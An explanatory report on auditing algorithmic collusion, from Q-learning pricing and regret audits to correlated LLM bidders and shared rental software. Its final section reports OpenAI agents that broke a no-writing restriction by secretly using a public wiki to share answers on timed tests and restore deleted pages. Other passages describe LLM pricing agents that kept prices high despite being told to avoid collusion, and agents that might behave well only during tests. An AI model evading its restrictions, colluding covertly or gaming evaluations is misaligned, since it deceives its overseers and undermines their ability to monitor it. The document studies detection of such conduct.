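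Tertulino and colleagues avoided this by checking that each hospital had a credential from a recognised authority before looking at any updates. The check rejected every false client, and the AUROC was 0.873, almost the same as without an attack. It could not stop an accredited hospital from sending harmful updates, but also taking the median of all the updates kept the AUROC at 0.893 even when two of the ten hospitals did so. Health authorities already know which hospitals exist, but a news site has no such list of its readers.

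## Auditing pricing and trading algorithms

When software sets prices, an investigator may be able to rerun it, change one of its prices or require a log of its choices. This access can help explain high prices, which may arise because costs or demand rose, the algorithms learned badly, or they learned to collude. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose substantially after both firms in a two-firm market switched to algorithmic pricing. The price rise alone does not show whether the algorithms were colluding.

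### Forcing one algorithm to cut its price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which algorithms learned to set prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, with one entry for each price the firm could charge after each pair of prices the two firms charged last time. After charging price $p$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, the algorithm updates one entry:

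$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit, usually 0.95. The algorithms started with random prices and gradually shifted to those with the highest entries. They could not communicate and had no instruction to collude.

Each unit cost 1 to produce. Two competing firms would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

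$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. With two firms, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on how the pricing algorithms learned. It was 0.85 in the main experiment, and fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. The algorithms typically needed between 400,000 and several million rounds to settle, which few real markets would allow.

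To find out why neither firm undercut the other, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round and then let it choose freely again. When both had settled on 1.78 and one was forced down to 1.74, the other cut its own price to about 1.54 on average, far lower than it needed to match. Most of these price wars ended within five to seven rounds, with both prices back where they had started. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and typically cost the firm that made it 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit.

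If the auditor forces a price cut at a random time, a common shock is unlikely to explain the reaction. The test still does not establish an agreement, because these algorithms punished price cuts without ever having agreed to do so.

### High prices from failed learning

Algorithms can also charge high prices because they have not learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study in which algorithms with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than algorithms that could remember and punish, so they tested their own algorithms in markets where collusion should not work. When they reduced the weight on future profit to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and up to about 0.12 of that could come from the limited choice of prices. In the main experiment, both algorithms found their most profitable response to each other in about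 half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect responses was 0.2 per cent.

Hartline and colleagues quote a re-examination by den Boer and colleagues, who thought the simulations gave insufficient evidence that such algorithms systematically learn to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design. This depends partly on how much the algorithms experiment and in what way. A high price is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the auditor also finds punishment or something else that keeps the price high.

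### Calibrated regret

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that does not look for punishment. Their idea is that a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market, including its rivals' current prices. They measure the shortfall by calibrated regret, the average profit a seller would have gained by consistently replacing each price it chose with another:

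$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\bigr]$$

In round $t$, the seller charges $p_t$ and would sell the amount $x_t(p)$ at price $p$. Each unit costs the seller $c$. The rule $\sigma$ assigns a replacement to each price, for example "charge 80 whenever you charged 100".

In an invented example, a hotel charges 100 on busy nights and 80 on quiet ones, and each occupied room costs it 20. Half of all nights are busy. If the hotels compete, the busy nights are those when a trade fair has filled the town, so a lower price brings in few extra guests. If they collude, rivals have empty rooms at 100, so a lower price would draw away many of their guests.

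| Night | Rooms sold at 80 | Rooms sold at 100 | Profit at 80 | Profit at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 30 | 18 | 1,800 | 1,440 |
| Busy, competition | 50 | 40 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Busy, collusion | 60 | 40 | 3,600 | 3,200 |

Under competition, neither replacement would raise profit, so the regret is zero. Every hotel in town can then raise its price for the fair and still pass the audit, as Hartline and colleagues intend. Under collusion, replacing the price of 100 with 80 would raise profit by 400 on each busy night. Half the nights are busy, so the regret averages 200 a night.

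The calculation holds the rivals' prices fixed, so it leaves out any price war that a cut would start. The algorithms in the forced-cut experiment would therefore tend to fail this audit, even when the threat of punishment made their high prices the best long-run choice. Hartline and colleagues count such strategies as collusive.

A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller recognises buyers who will not pay much, charges them 0.30, and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No fixed price would earn more, so the seller passes the weaker test. But it has positive calibrated regret, because replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would raise its profit.

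### How much data the audit needs

The auditor can see how many rooms the hotel sold at 100, but not how many it would have sold at 80 on the same night. In the 2024 audit, the seller solves this by sometimes choosing prices at random and recording the probability of each. The auditor then divides the sales at a price by its probability, so sales at rarely used prices count for more. If the hotel charges 80 on a random tenth of busy nights and sells 60 rooms each time, the auditor counts 600 for each of those nights and zero for the rest, which gives the correct average of 60.

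This version requires every possible price to have some chance of being used in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop that requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. If a price had no chance of being used, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it might have charged. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales. An honest hotel with 100 rooms that always charged a price of 100 on busy nights would fail, because the auditor would assume it could have filled every room at a price of 80. The seller has to supply the evidence that clears it, so a failed audit may only mean that the seller experimented too little with its prices.

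The auditor chooses a tolerated regret $r$. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most $r$, even on these unfavourable assumptions, passes with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. A seller fails with the same probability if its regret is at least $2r$ at every cost the auditor considers possible. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

$$T \ge 2\ln\left(\frac{2k^2}{\epsilon}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+1\right)^2$$

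where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ is the highest price, and $m$ is the smallest probability with which the seller uses any price it might charge. With two prices, a 5 per cent error rate, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a tolerated regret of 5 per cent of the highest price, the formula gives about 2 million rounds. A hotel that set one price a night would need more than 5,000 years. Hartline and colleagues accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales. Experimenting less often would cost the seller less profit but require even more data.

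### Sellers that look expensive to run

The auditor may also not know the seller's costs. Both versions of the audit give the seller the benefit of the doubt, using whichever cost in a permitted range makes its regret smallest. For the colluding hotel, replacing 100 with 80 on a busy night changes profit by

$$60(80-c) - 40(100-c) = 800 - 20c$$

This is 400 at the true cost of 20 but zero at a cost of 40. The hotel's quiet-night price also looks sensible at a cost of 40, so the hotel passes the audit if the auditor thinks that cost is plausible.

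Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in million-round simulations of two competing Q-learning sellers. The sellers, whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2, usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor who used a cut-off of 0.006 and allowed for the higher cost would miss the high prices. The researchers suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, or requiring pricing software to log the costs users enter.

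That comparison leaves out the audit's margin for statistical error. These sellers experimented in only 1 per cent of rounds, spread over 19 prices, so the margin after a million rounds would be larger than any possible regret. They would fail the complete rule, but so would an honest seller that experimented as rarely. Even perfect data would not remove the difficulty with costs, since the exact regret was also low at an assumed cost of 0.25.

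These sellers kept no record of their rivals' prices, so they could not have followed a strategy of punishing price cuts. Their high prices came from inaccurate profit estimates. The regret audit treats such failed learning the same way as collusion, and Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that good pricing algorithms are readily available. This may be a reasonable rule for protecting customers, but it makes a failed audit poor evidence of a conspiracy.

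Common cost shocks can also distort the audit's results, because it assumes that a seller's cost never changes. A seller that honestly charged 80 when energy was cheap and 100 when it was expensive might look as though it should have charged 90 throughout. The audit also examines one seller at a time, so it can miss coordination that leaves each seller's prices unchanged and appears only in how the sellers' prices move together.

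### Trading algorithms that hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose several traders learn that a share is worth more than its price. Each wants to buy, but heavy buying pushes up the price and reveals what they know. They would earn more in total if they all bought cautiously, but each would gain by buying a little more than the others.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which traders learned by reinforcement. The traders kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent, and their collusion made the market less efficient. Yang (2025), in discussion slides with the same title, describes the traders as Q-learning algorithms in a repeated version of a standard trading model from 1985.

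The simulations produced this result in two ways. In the first, traders could learn to punish anyone who departed from the usual pattern, with price movements triggering the punishment. In the second, according to Fair Observer's summary, the algorithms could share the same learning biases. An auditor who forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively should find retaliation in the first case but not in the second. This test would be harder to interpret than one involving posted prices, because news and other people's orders also move share prices and might trigger the same retaliation.

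In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", taking it to mean a secret agreement and to suggest wrongdoing. US price-fixing law also requires an agreement, but under the harm-based definition of Foxabbott and colleagues, the traders' behaviour could count as collusion whichever way they learned it. The simulations show that such behaviour is possible but do not measure how common it is in real markets.

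### Agents that write down their reasoning

Language models can start with sensible prices instead of learning from scratch. *Position* (2026), a paper from Mila, IBM Research and Tara Research, reports experiments with models that write out their reasoning before choosing a price. Most of the experiments used a small, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Two copies set prices for 300 rounds in nearly the same market as in the 2020 experiments, starting close to the competitive price of 1.47. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 20 times.

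| Model and instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek, maximise profit by colluding | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek, maximise profit but avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit but avoid collusion | 1.47 | 0.00 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning agents tend to collude even when told not to, but the table only partly supports this. When the DeepSeek agents were told to avoid collusion, prices rose but profits fell, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the profit gain ran from about −0.10 to 0.47. The researchers call this behaviour less rational, and it looks more like poor pricing than successful collusion. GPT-5.4 priced competitively when given the same instruction.

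They also assume that only collusion can raise profits above the competitive level, but the Q-learning sellers without memory earned such profits without colluding. Forcing a price cut would have better tested whether the agents were keeping prices high by threatening each other.

The researchers tested whether an investigator could instead detect collusion by reading the agents' reasoning. They changed the DeepSeek model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal numerical states while it wrote. They derived the pattern from rounds that had led to unusually high or low later profits. The profit gain was 0.01 under the strongest push towards competition and 0.78 under the strongest push towards high prices. They then had a language model judge from the reasoning whether the agent was colluding. Its average probability of answering "yes" stayed between 32 and 34 per cent across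 the whole range of pushes.

Seven judge models did no better. Across them, the correlation between the strength of the push and the probability of "yes" was 0.025, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers infer that written reasoning is not a reliable sign of collusive behaviour.

However, the judges' suspicion scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, suggest that the reasoning did change. The average score from one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, fell steadily from 7.6 for the most competitive agents to 3.2 for those with the highest profits. An investigator who read the text this way would suspect the wrong agents, but a judge trained on labelled examples might be able to use the same differences. Judges also noticed some open collusion. When the researchers explicitly told agents to collude, one judge's average score rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

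### Certification before use

*Position* proposes requiring reasoning agents to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. The test cases would be secret and change often. Examiners would judge agents by their prices and profits, and require prices near the competitive level so that an agent could not pass by pricing badly. Each agent would face copies of itself as well as known competitive and collusive opponents. A certificate would apply to one set of instructions, and changing them or retraining the model would void it.

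One objection is that software should be allowed to follow rivals' prices because people are. The researchers reply that the law tolerates this in people only because it is hard to sustain and almost impossible to prohibit, and that it is no longer hard to sustain when AI agents do it. Another objection is that simple simulated markets may not predict behaviour in real ones. The researchers answer that real markets are often more predictable, which could make collusion easier. But an examiner needs to know costs and demand to calculate the competitive price. These are known in a simulation but not in most real markets, so a certified agent could still raise prices there without anyone being able to measure by how much.

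An agent might also recognise the test and price competitively only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's cars reduced emissions during official tests. The researchers suggest that probes of a model's internal states might reveal whether it has done so. Hartline and colleagues cited Volkswagen as a reason not to rely on testing pricing software in advance. Their audit avoids the problem by using records of the prices sellers actually charged.

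## Allowing for shared models, suppliers and owners

Shared models, suppliers and owners can make competing firms act alike, and customers may lose out even if nobody conspires. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that customers are worse off when rival firms' algorithms make more similar predictions.

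### Bids that look competitive one at a time

Suppose two bidders compete for an object, the higher bid wins, and each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, both are below $x$ with probability $x^2$, and the expected highest bid is

$$\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x \, dx = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the two bids are always equal, the expected highest bid is 1/2. The seller then receives a quarter less on average, although each bidder's own bids have the same distribution as before.

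*Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, by Xin Xu and colleagues, starts from this example. A marginal is the distribution of a single bidder's bids. The paper proves that no amount of data on one bidder can reveal the link, and argues that regret audits would also miss it if honest bids are equally noisy.

The proof requires whatever moves the bids together to be new in every round. If it carries over, each bidder's own bids become correlated over time, which a test of one bidder can detect. The bidders also must not lose too often to outsiders. In one simulation with two linked bidders and two outsiders, the pair won 48.7 per cent of auctions instead of 50 but made more profit. Against a single outsider that always bid 0.9, the pair's profit fell by almost half.

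Comparing the two bidders' residuals reveals the link between them, but it doesn't explain what caused it.

### Twenty models in the same auction

Xu and colleagues ran simulated auctions with 20 language models from 19 developers to test whether a shared AI model is enough to link bidders. They gave each model three different prompts, as if three firms had deployed it, making 60 agents. All the agents bid on the same 200 orders at each of five temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely one.

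The researchers subtracted the effect of the orders on each agent's bids and correlated the residuals. Their strictest controls covered six features of each order, including size and urgency, plus the squares and interactions of these features. They calculated each residual from an equation fitted to other rounds, so overfitting could not create a correlation.

| Temperature | Average correlation, same model | 95% interval | Average correlation, different models |
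|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

The paper's main result is that, at a temperature of 0.3, the correlation was 0.053 between two deployments of one model and 0.0001 between different models. The interval for a shared model excludes zero only at that temperature. There is stronger evidence that the correlation falls as temperature rises (p = 0.002). Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature, but raising it also made the bids more scattered, so firms might bid less well.

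A correlation of 0.053 is so small that an auditor comparing two such agents would need about 2,800 shared rounds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level. This figure is an average, and the correlation varies widely between developers, from −0.05 to 0.17.

The agents had no contact and saw the same orders, so the remaining correlation probably arises because they reacted to the orders in a similar way that the equations did not capture. For example, a model might round its bids unusually for large orders. An auditor with a more flexible equation might remove this correlation too.

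### Whether different models are independent

The near-zero correlation between different models may not apply to other models or tasks. Most of the 20 models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Studies of models' mistakes have found much stronger correlations between models from different developers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

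Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

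Some of the correlation between models' errors comes from common shocks, because every model can separately get a hard question wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that allowing for each question's difficulty removed most of the apparent correlation and sometimes made it negative. But difficulty had to be estimated from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the question is rated as hard and their shared error no longer counts as correlation. An analysis of only OpenAI's models found almost no correlation, but it appeared once other developers' models were added.

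A sufficiently flexible null model can provably explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour, so a correlation of zero under very rich controls is weak evidence that agents are independent.

It helps to measure difficulty separately. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions that had each been answered by 100 people and sorted them into three groups by how much the people disagreed. Shuffling each model's errors within these groups gave an average correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data. Three groups are a coarse control, but difficulty for people does not seem to explain most of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues also found that adjusting for difficulty made almost no difference on one of their two datasets, but they measured difficulty with weaker models, whose errors were only weakly related to those of the leading models.

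A still higher figure comes from Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, who compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the outcome itself is a common shock. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the outcomes are yes. Their forecasts have nothing in common, but their errors have a correlation of

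$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 is the variance of the forecasts. Spiro's figure is therefore poor evidence that the models think alike.

Xu and colleagues suggest that different models behave less alike when bidding than when forecasting because bidding has no correct answer. That may be true of their simulated orders, but if agents first have to estimate what an asset is worth, shared errors could push their bids up or down together even when they run on different models.

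### How alike lawful bidders already are

An analyst setting a threshold for a pairwise screen needs to know how strongly lawful bidders are correlated. Xu and colleagues measured this in a live auction on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have theirs added to the chain. The data cover 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

A screen that flags 5 per cent of lawful pairs must set its threshold at the 95th percentile of their correlations:

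$$\tau = F^{-1}(0.95)$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of correlations among lawful pairs. If the bidders were independent, these correlations would come only from chance and would shrink as the data grew. To check whether they shrank, the researchers took 55 pairs with at least 3,000 shared rounds and computed the correlations using different numbers of those rounds.

| Rounds used | 95th percentile after shuffling | 95th percentile in the real data |
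|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.153 | 0.910 |
| 300 | 0.085 | 0.902 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.898 |
| 3,000 | 0.028 | 0.893 |

Adding data almost eliminated the chance correlations but hardly changed the real ones, because it makes the estimate of each pair's correlation more precise without making the pair less correlated.

Many of these pairs had a single owner, since one company may lawfully bid under several names. Removing the known cases from the full data lowered the threshold to 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, on the assumption that they share infrastructure, lowered it further, to 0.50. If some of them are really competitors, 0.50 is too low. Subtracting five common factors from the bids did not solve the problem either, because the 95th percentile was still 0.825.

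Colluders could therefore stay below the threshold and still harm sellers. The researchers estimate that five bidders with a correlation of 0.50 would cost sellers about 4.6 per cent of their revenue.

However, the remaining pairs may include more with a single owner, or even some colluders, because the researchers could identify the operators of only 9 of the 39 builders in the 24-day data. Including such pairs would make lawful competitors look more alike than they are. The range of 0.50 to 0.81 is also specific to this market. Block builders do not run language models, so the range does not show how strongly lawful AI agents would be correlated.

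### Counting decision-makers

Five pairs of Ethereum builders bid with correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other. A screen would flag these pairs first, but a single operator ran both builders in each pair. Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that separates this lawful arrangement from a conspiracy. They propose that regulators instead count the independent decision-makers in a market.

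One study tested whether correlated bids could identify builders with the same operator, using one day of data in which labels linked 24 pairs of builders to six operators. The AUROC was 0.951. At a threshold of 0.80, the method found 23 of the 24 pairs and flagged 5.4 per cent of the other pairs.

With so few operators, the AUROC has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 0.754 to 0.993. The false-positive rate may be overestimated, because some of the "other" pairs could share an operator that the labels missed. If the rate is accurate, 500 innocent pairs would produce 27 false flags, more than the 23 correct ones.

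The count matters because regulators often judge competition by concentration. The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the bidders' shares, so it is 0.1 for ten equal bidders and 1 for a single bidder. Xu and colleagues calculated the index from how often each builder had the leading bid.

| How the researchers grouped the bidders | Groups | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
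|---|---|---|---|
| Each name separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

Most of the change comes from the labels. Without them, grouping by similar bids raised the index by 42 to 143 per cent, depending on the settings. At one threshold, this method split a single operator's five names and merged two operators that the labels listed separately. Regulators would therefore still need ownership records. The labels used here also cannot cover a builder that has never won an auction.

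Another approach is to convert the correlation directly into a number of independent agents. Kohli does this for panels of AI judges with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families counted as only 2.2 independent judges. But a common shock lowers this count just as a shared decision-maker would. In the petrol town where 20 stations acted independently and had a correlation of 0.5, the formula would give 1.9 stations. An analyst who wants to measure competition this way has to remove the shock first.

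### One agency for rival advertisers

Online advertising provides a test of whether behaviour can reveal coordination, and not only a shared decision-maker. Search engines auction the advertising slots on their results pages, and rival advertisers often hire the same agency to bid for them. The agency might bid for each client separately, or lower one client's bid to make another's slot cheaper. *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to distinguish separate bidding from coordinated bidding.

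In their example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the four slots receive 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below. If all five compete, the second to fifth bids are 3.15, 2.30, 1.60 and 1. Now suppose that one agency represents the first and third advertisers. The test looks at the third bid, $b_3$:

$$J = \frac{b_3x_2 - b_4x_3}{x_2 - x_3} - \frac{b_4x_3 - b_5x_4}{x_3 - x_4}$$

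Here $x_s$ is the number of clicks in slot $s$. The first fraction is the extra cost per extra click of having slot 2 instead of slot 3, and the second is the same for slot 3 instead of slot 4. Under competition, each extra click should cost at least as much near the top of the page as lower down, so $J$ should not be negative. In the example, $J$ is 3 − 2 = 1.

The agency can lower the third bid to 1.80, which makes $J$ zero. The advertiser in second place also bids less, and the search engine's revenue falls from 96 to 86. In a single auction, these bids could still pass for competition among advertisers with slightly different values. But advertisers' quality scores, which also affect their rank and price, change from auction to auction. Competing bids would then produce a range of positive values of $J$, while the agency's bids would keep $J$ near zero. An agency less concerned with looking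 competitive could cut the third bid to 1.60, which makes $J$ negative.

Decarolis and colleagues applied this to 71 popular search terms from 2010 and 2011, each with two advertisers that shared an agency. They classed a term as competitive if the 95 per cent interval for the median of $J$ was entirely above zero. There were 32 competitive terms, 36 whose interval included zero, and 3 whose interval was entirely below zero. They concluded that the agency coordinated bids on the other 39 terms, or 55 per cent, and that this cost the search engine up to 7.9 per cent of its revenue on the 36 terms with mild coordination.

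The rule makes coordination the default whenever the data are too noisy to exclude zero, which happened in 36 of the 39 cases. The intervals are probably too narrow, because successive auctions are not independent. Every term in the dataset had a shared agency, so the data cannot give a false-positive rate. As a partial check, the researchers calculated $J$ for Yahoo auctions from 2008, when shared agencies were probably rare, and the median was clearly positive. Using these auctions to set the cut-off raised the share of terms classified as coordinated to 70 per cent.

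The method shows that behaviour can help distinguish agents that merely share an intermediary from agents whose intermediary coordinates them, but it does not identify illegal coordination. Decarolis and colleagues say that coordinated bidding by a shared agency is generally lawful in the US and the EU, because the agency is an independent business acting on its own initiative. It might be unlawful if the advertisers hired the agency to coordinate their bids, but the bids could be the same in both cases. Robust bidding screens have a similar limit, because one owner lawfully bidding under several names could also fail them.

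### Landlords with the same software

Many US landlords use software that recommends rents. The two main programs were RealPage's YieldStar and a rival, LRO, until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging a scheme to reduce competition among landlords, and the two sides settled in November 2025.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found a legitimate reason for rents to move together among landlords who use pricing software. The software responds faster to the market, so these landlords cut rents more than others did in the 2008–2010 recession and raised them more in the recovery. To check for coordination as well, the researchers compared a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which all users of a program maximise their joint profit.

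They first estimated how tenants respond to rents, which gives the markup each model predicts. Subtracting the markup from the rent gives the building's implied cost. If a model is right, unexplained changes in this cost should be unrelated to how many similar buildings compete nearby, since that affects markups but not costs. The test favours whichever model comes closer to meeting this condition.

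For 2009 to 2017, the data significantly favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar users (test statistic 2.93) and among LRO users (2.67). There was no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users. After the merger, the statistic for all users together was 1.48, which is inconclusive. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month per affected home in 2019.

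This supports counting decision-makers by software as well as by owner. Ownership was very dispersed, with a Herfindahl index below 0.008 in the cities studied, so counting only owners would suggest fierce competition. But the test depends on the estimates of demand and cost. Calder-Wang and Kim also stress that they do not detect any act of coordination or judge whether it was legal.

Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, gets closer to the legal question by asking whether firms agreed to adopt the same software. Suppose a firm that charges $p$ sells $a - bp + dP$ units when its rivals charge $P$ on average. If firms adopt the software independently, Harrington's model predicts that users and non-users both charge an average of

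$$\frac{\mu + bc}{2b - d}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $a$, which varies with demand, and $c$ is the cost per unit. The share of firms using the software does not appear in this formula. If the firms and the developer have an agreement, the developer designs the software to benefit its users as a group, and their average price rises as more firms adopt it. Harrington proposes this rise as a plus factor, to be weighed with other evidence of an agreement. After beginning the study, Harrington was retained by a defendant in a lawsuit over hotels' use of a data analytics company.

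Rents follow the pattern that Harrington associates with an agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings using a program charged more and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same one. But they warn that a cost increase affecting the whole neighbourhood could produce the same pattern.

Sharing information can also change prices without collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose calculating which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords competed with any possible information about the market. If those costs are implausible, the rents point to collusion sustained by the threat of punishment. Lower rents fall into what they call a "gray zone", where better information is enough to explain them.

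## Using AI agents' messages, internal states and repeated runs

A regulator studying rents or bids usually has to infer contact between firms from their prices. The operator of a group of AI agents can often read their messages to each other, record the models' internal states while they write, and rerun the same situation with one thing changed. This is much better evidence than prices alone, but an analyst can still mistake shared circumstances for coordination.

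### Messages on a public wiki

In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models. The agents were working through timed sets of questions, usually five per set, and had to find the answers on the web. They were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, and they used the wiki to evade this and other restrictions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used the wiki to coordinate.

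The agents began in late May by posting lists of useful links. From 16 June they wrote to each other directly, asked for answers and pooled their results. The cooperation was visible in the posts, so discovering it required no statistical test. collusion.wiki calls it collusion because the agents gained an advantage in a way their developers did not intend.

The researchers think the agents' written reasoning, which is internal to OpenAI, would reveal much more about their motives than the posts do. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported two days later that researchers had also found activity on at least 12 more websites, some of it outside the original dates. The log from one wiki can therefore show that agents were in contact, but an agent that never posted there may still have coordinated somewhere else.

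### A permutation test that could not fail

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tried to measure how much of the activity was coordinated, using the times of the edits. The study counted pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. A permutation test then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and repeated the count each time. If agents were answering each other, the real data should contain more cross-agent pairs than the shuffled data.

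A flaw in the first attempt produced a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination. The program discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before shuffling, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent. Shuffling could only lower that count by turning some of them into same-agent pairs. No shuffle matched the real count, so the p-value was 1/2,001, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

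Suppose a page has three edits, the first two by agent A and the third by agent B. The analyst discards the pair of edits by A and keeps the two cross-agent pairs. When the names are shuffled across the three edits, both pairs remain cross-agent only if B stays third. Otherwise one becomes a same-agent pair, so the shuffled average is about 1.3 cross-agent pairs, compared with an actual count of 2. If the analyst keeps all three pairs, every shuffle gives exactly two cross-agent pairs, and the apparent evidence disappears. The test was circular because the analyst had already used the labels being tested to select the data. Murtuza noticed only because the number of cross-agent pairs equalled the total number of pairs.

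The corrected test kept pairs regardless of who had made the edits. It left out agents with fewer than five edits. It also left out eight general pages, such as the front page, which many agents edited whether or not they were coordinating. Including those pages would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513.

Of the 27,162 pairs of edits, 88.55 per cent were by different agents, a significantly smaller share than in the shuffled data (p = 0.001). The edits therefore clustered within agents rather than across them. Agents often made several edits in a row to a page they were already working on.

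This does not contradict the cooperation in the posts. Murtuza warns that the test had limited power to detect clustering across agents. It covered 606 agents, and if they had all been equally active, more than 99 per cent of the shuffled pairs would have involved two different agents, so even perfect coordination could have raised that figure by less than one percentage point. Timing would also have been weak evidence, because agents with the same timed questions might edit the same page within hours without reading each other's posts.

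The text of the posts was more informative, but only after Murtuza had read some of them. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" matched 33 of 13,692 edits. Adding the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay" and "cohort", raised this to 4,320, or 31.6 per cent. In a sample of 132 flagged edits, each contained at least one of the more distinctive terms, which makes accidental matches less likely but does not establish how many edits were messages to other agents.

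The log also records 62 edits in which agents under 53 different names restored pages that the wiki's volunteer moderator had deleted. The agents may have been working together to keep the pages, but each could also have reacted separately to losing a page it was using, in which case the deletions were a common shock.

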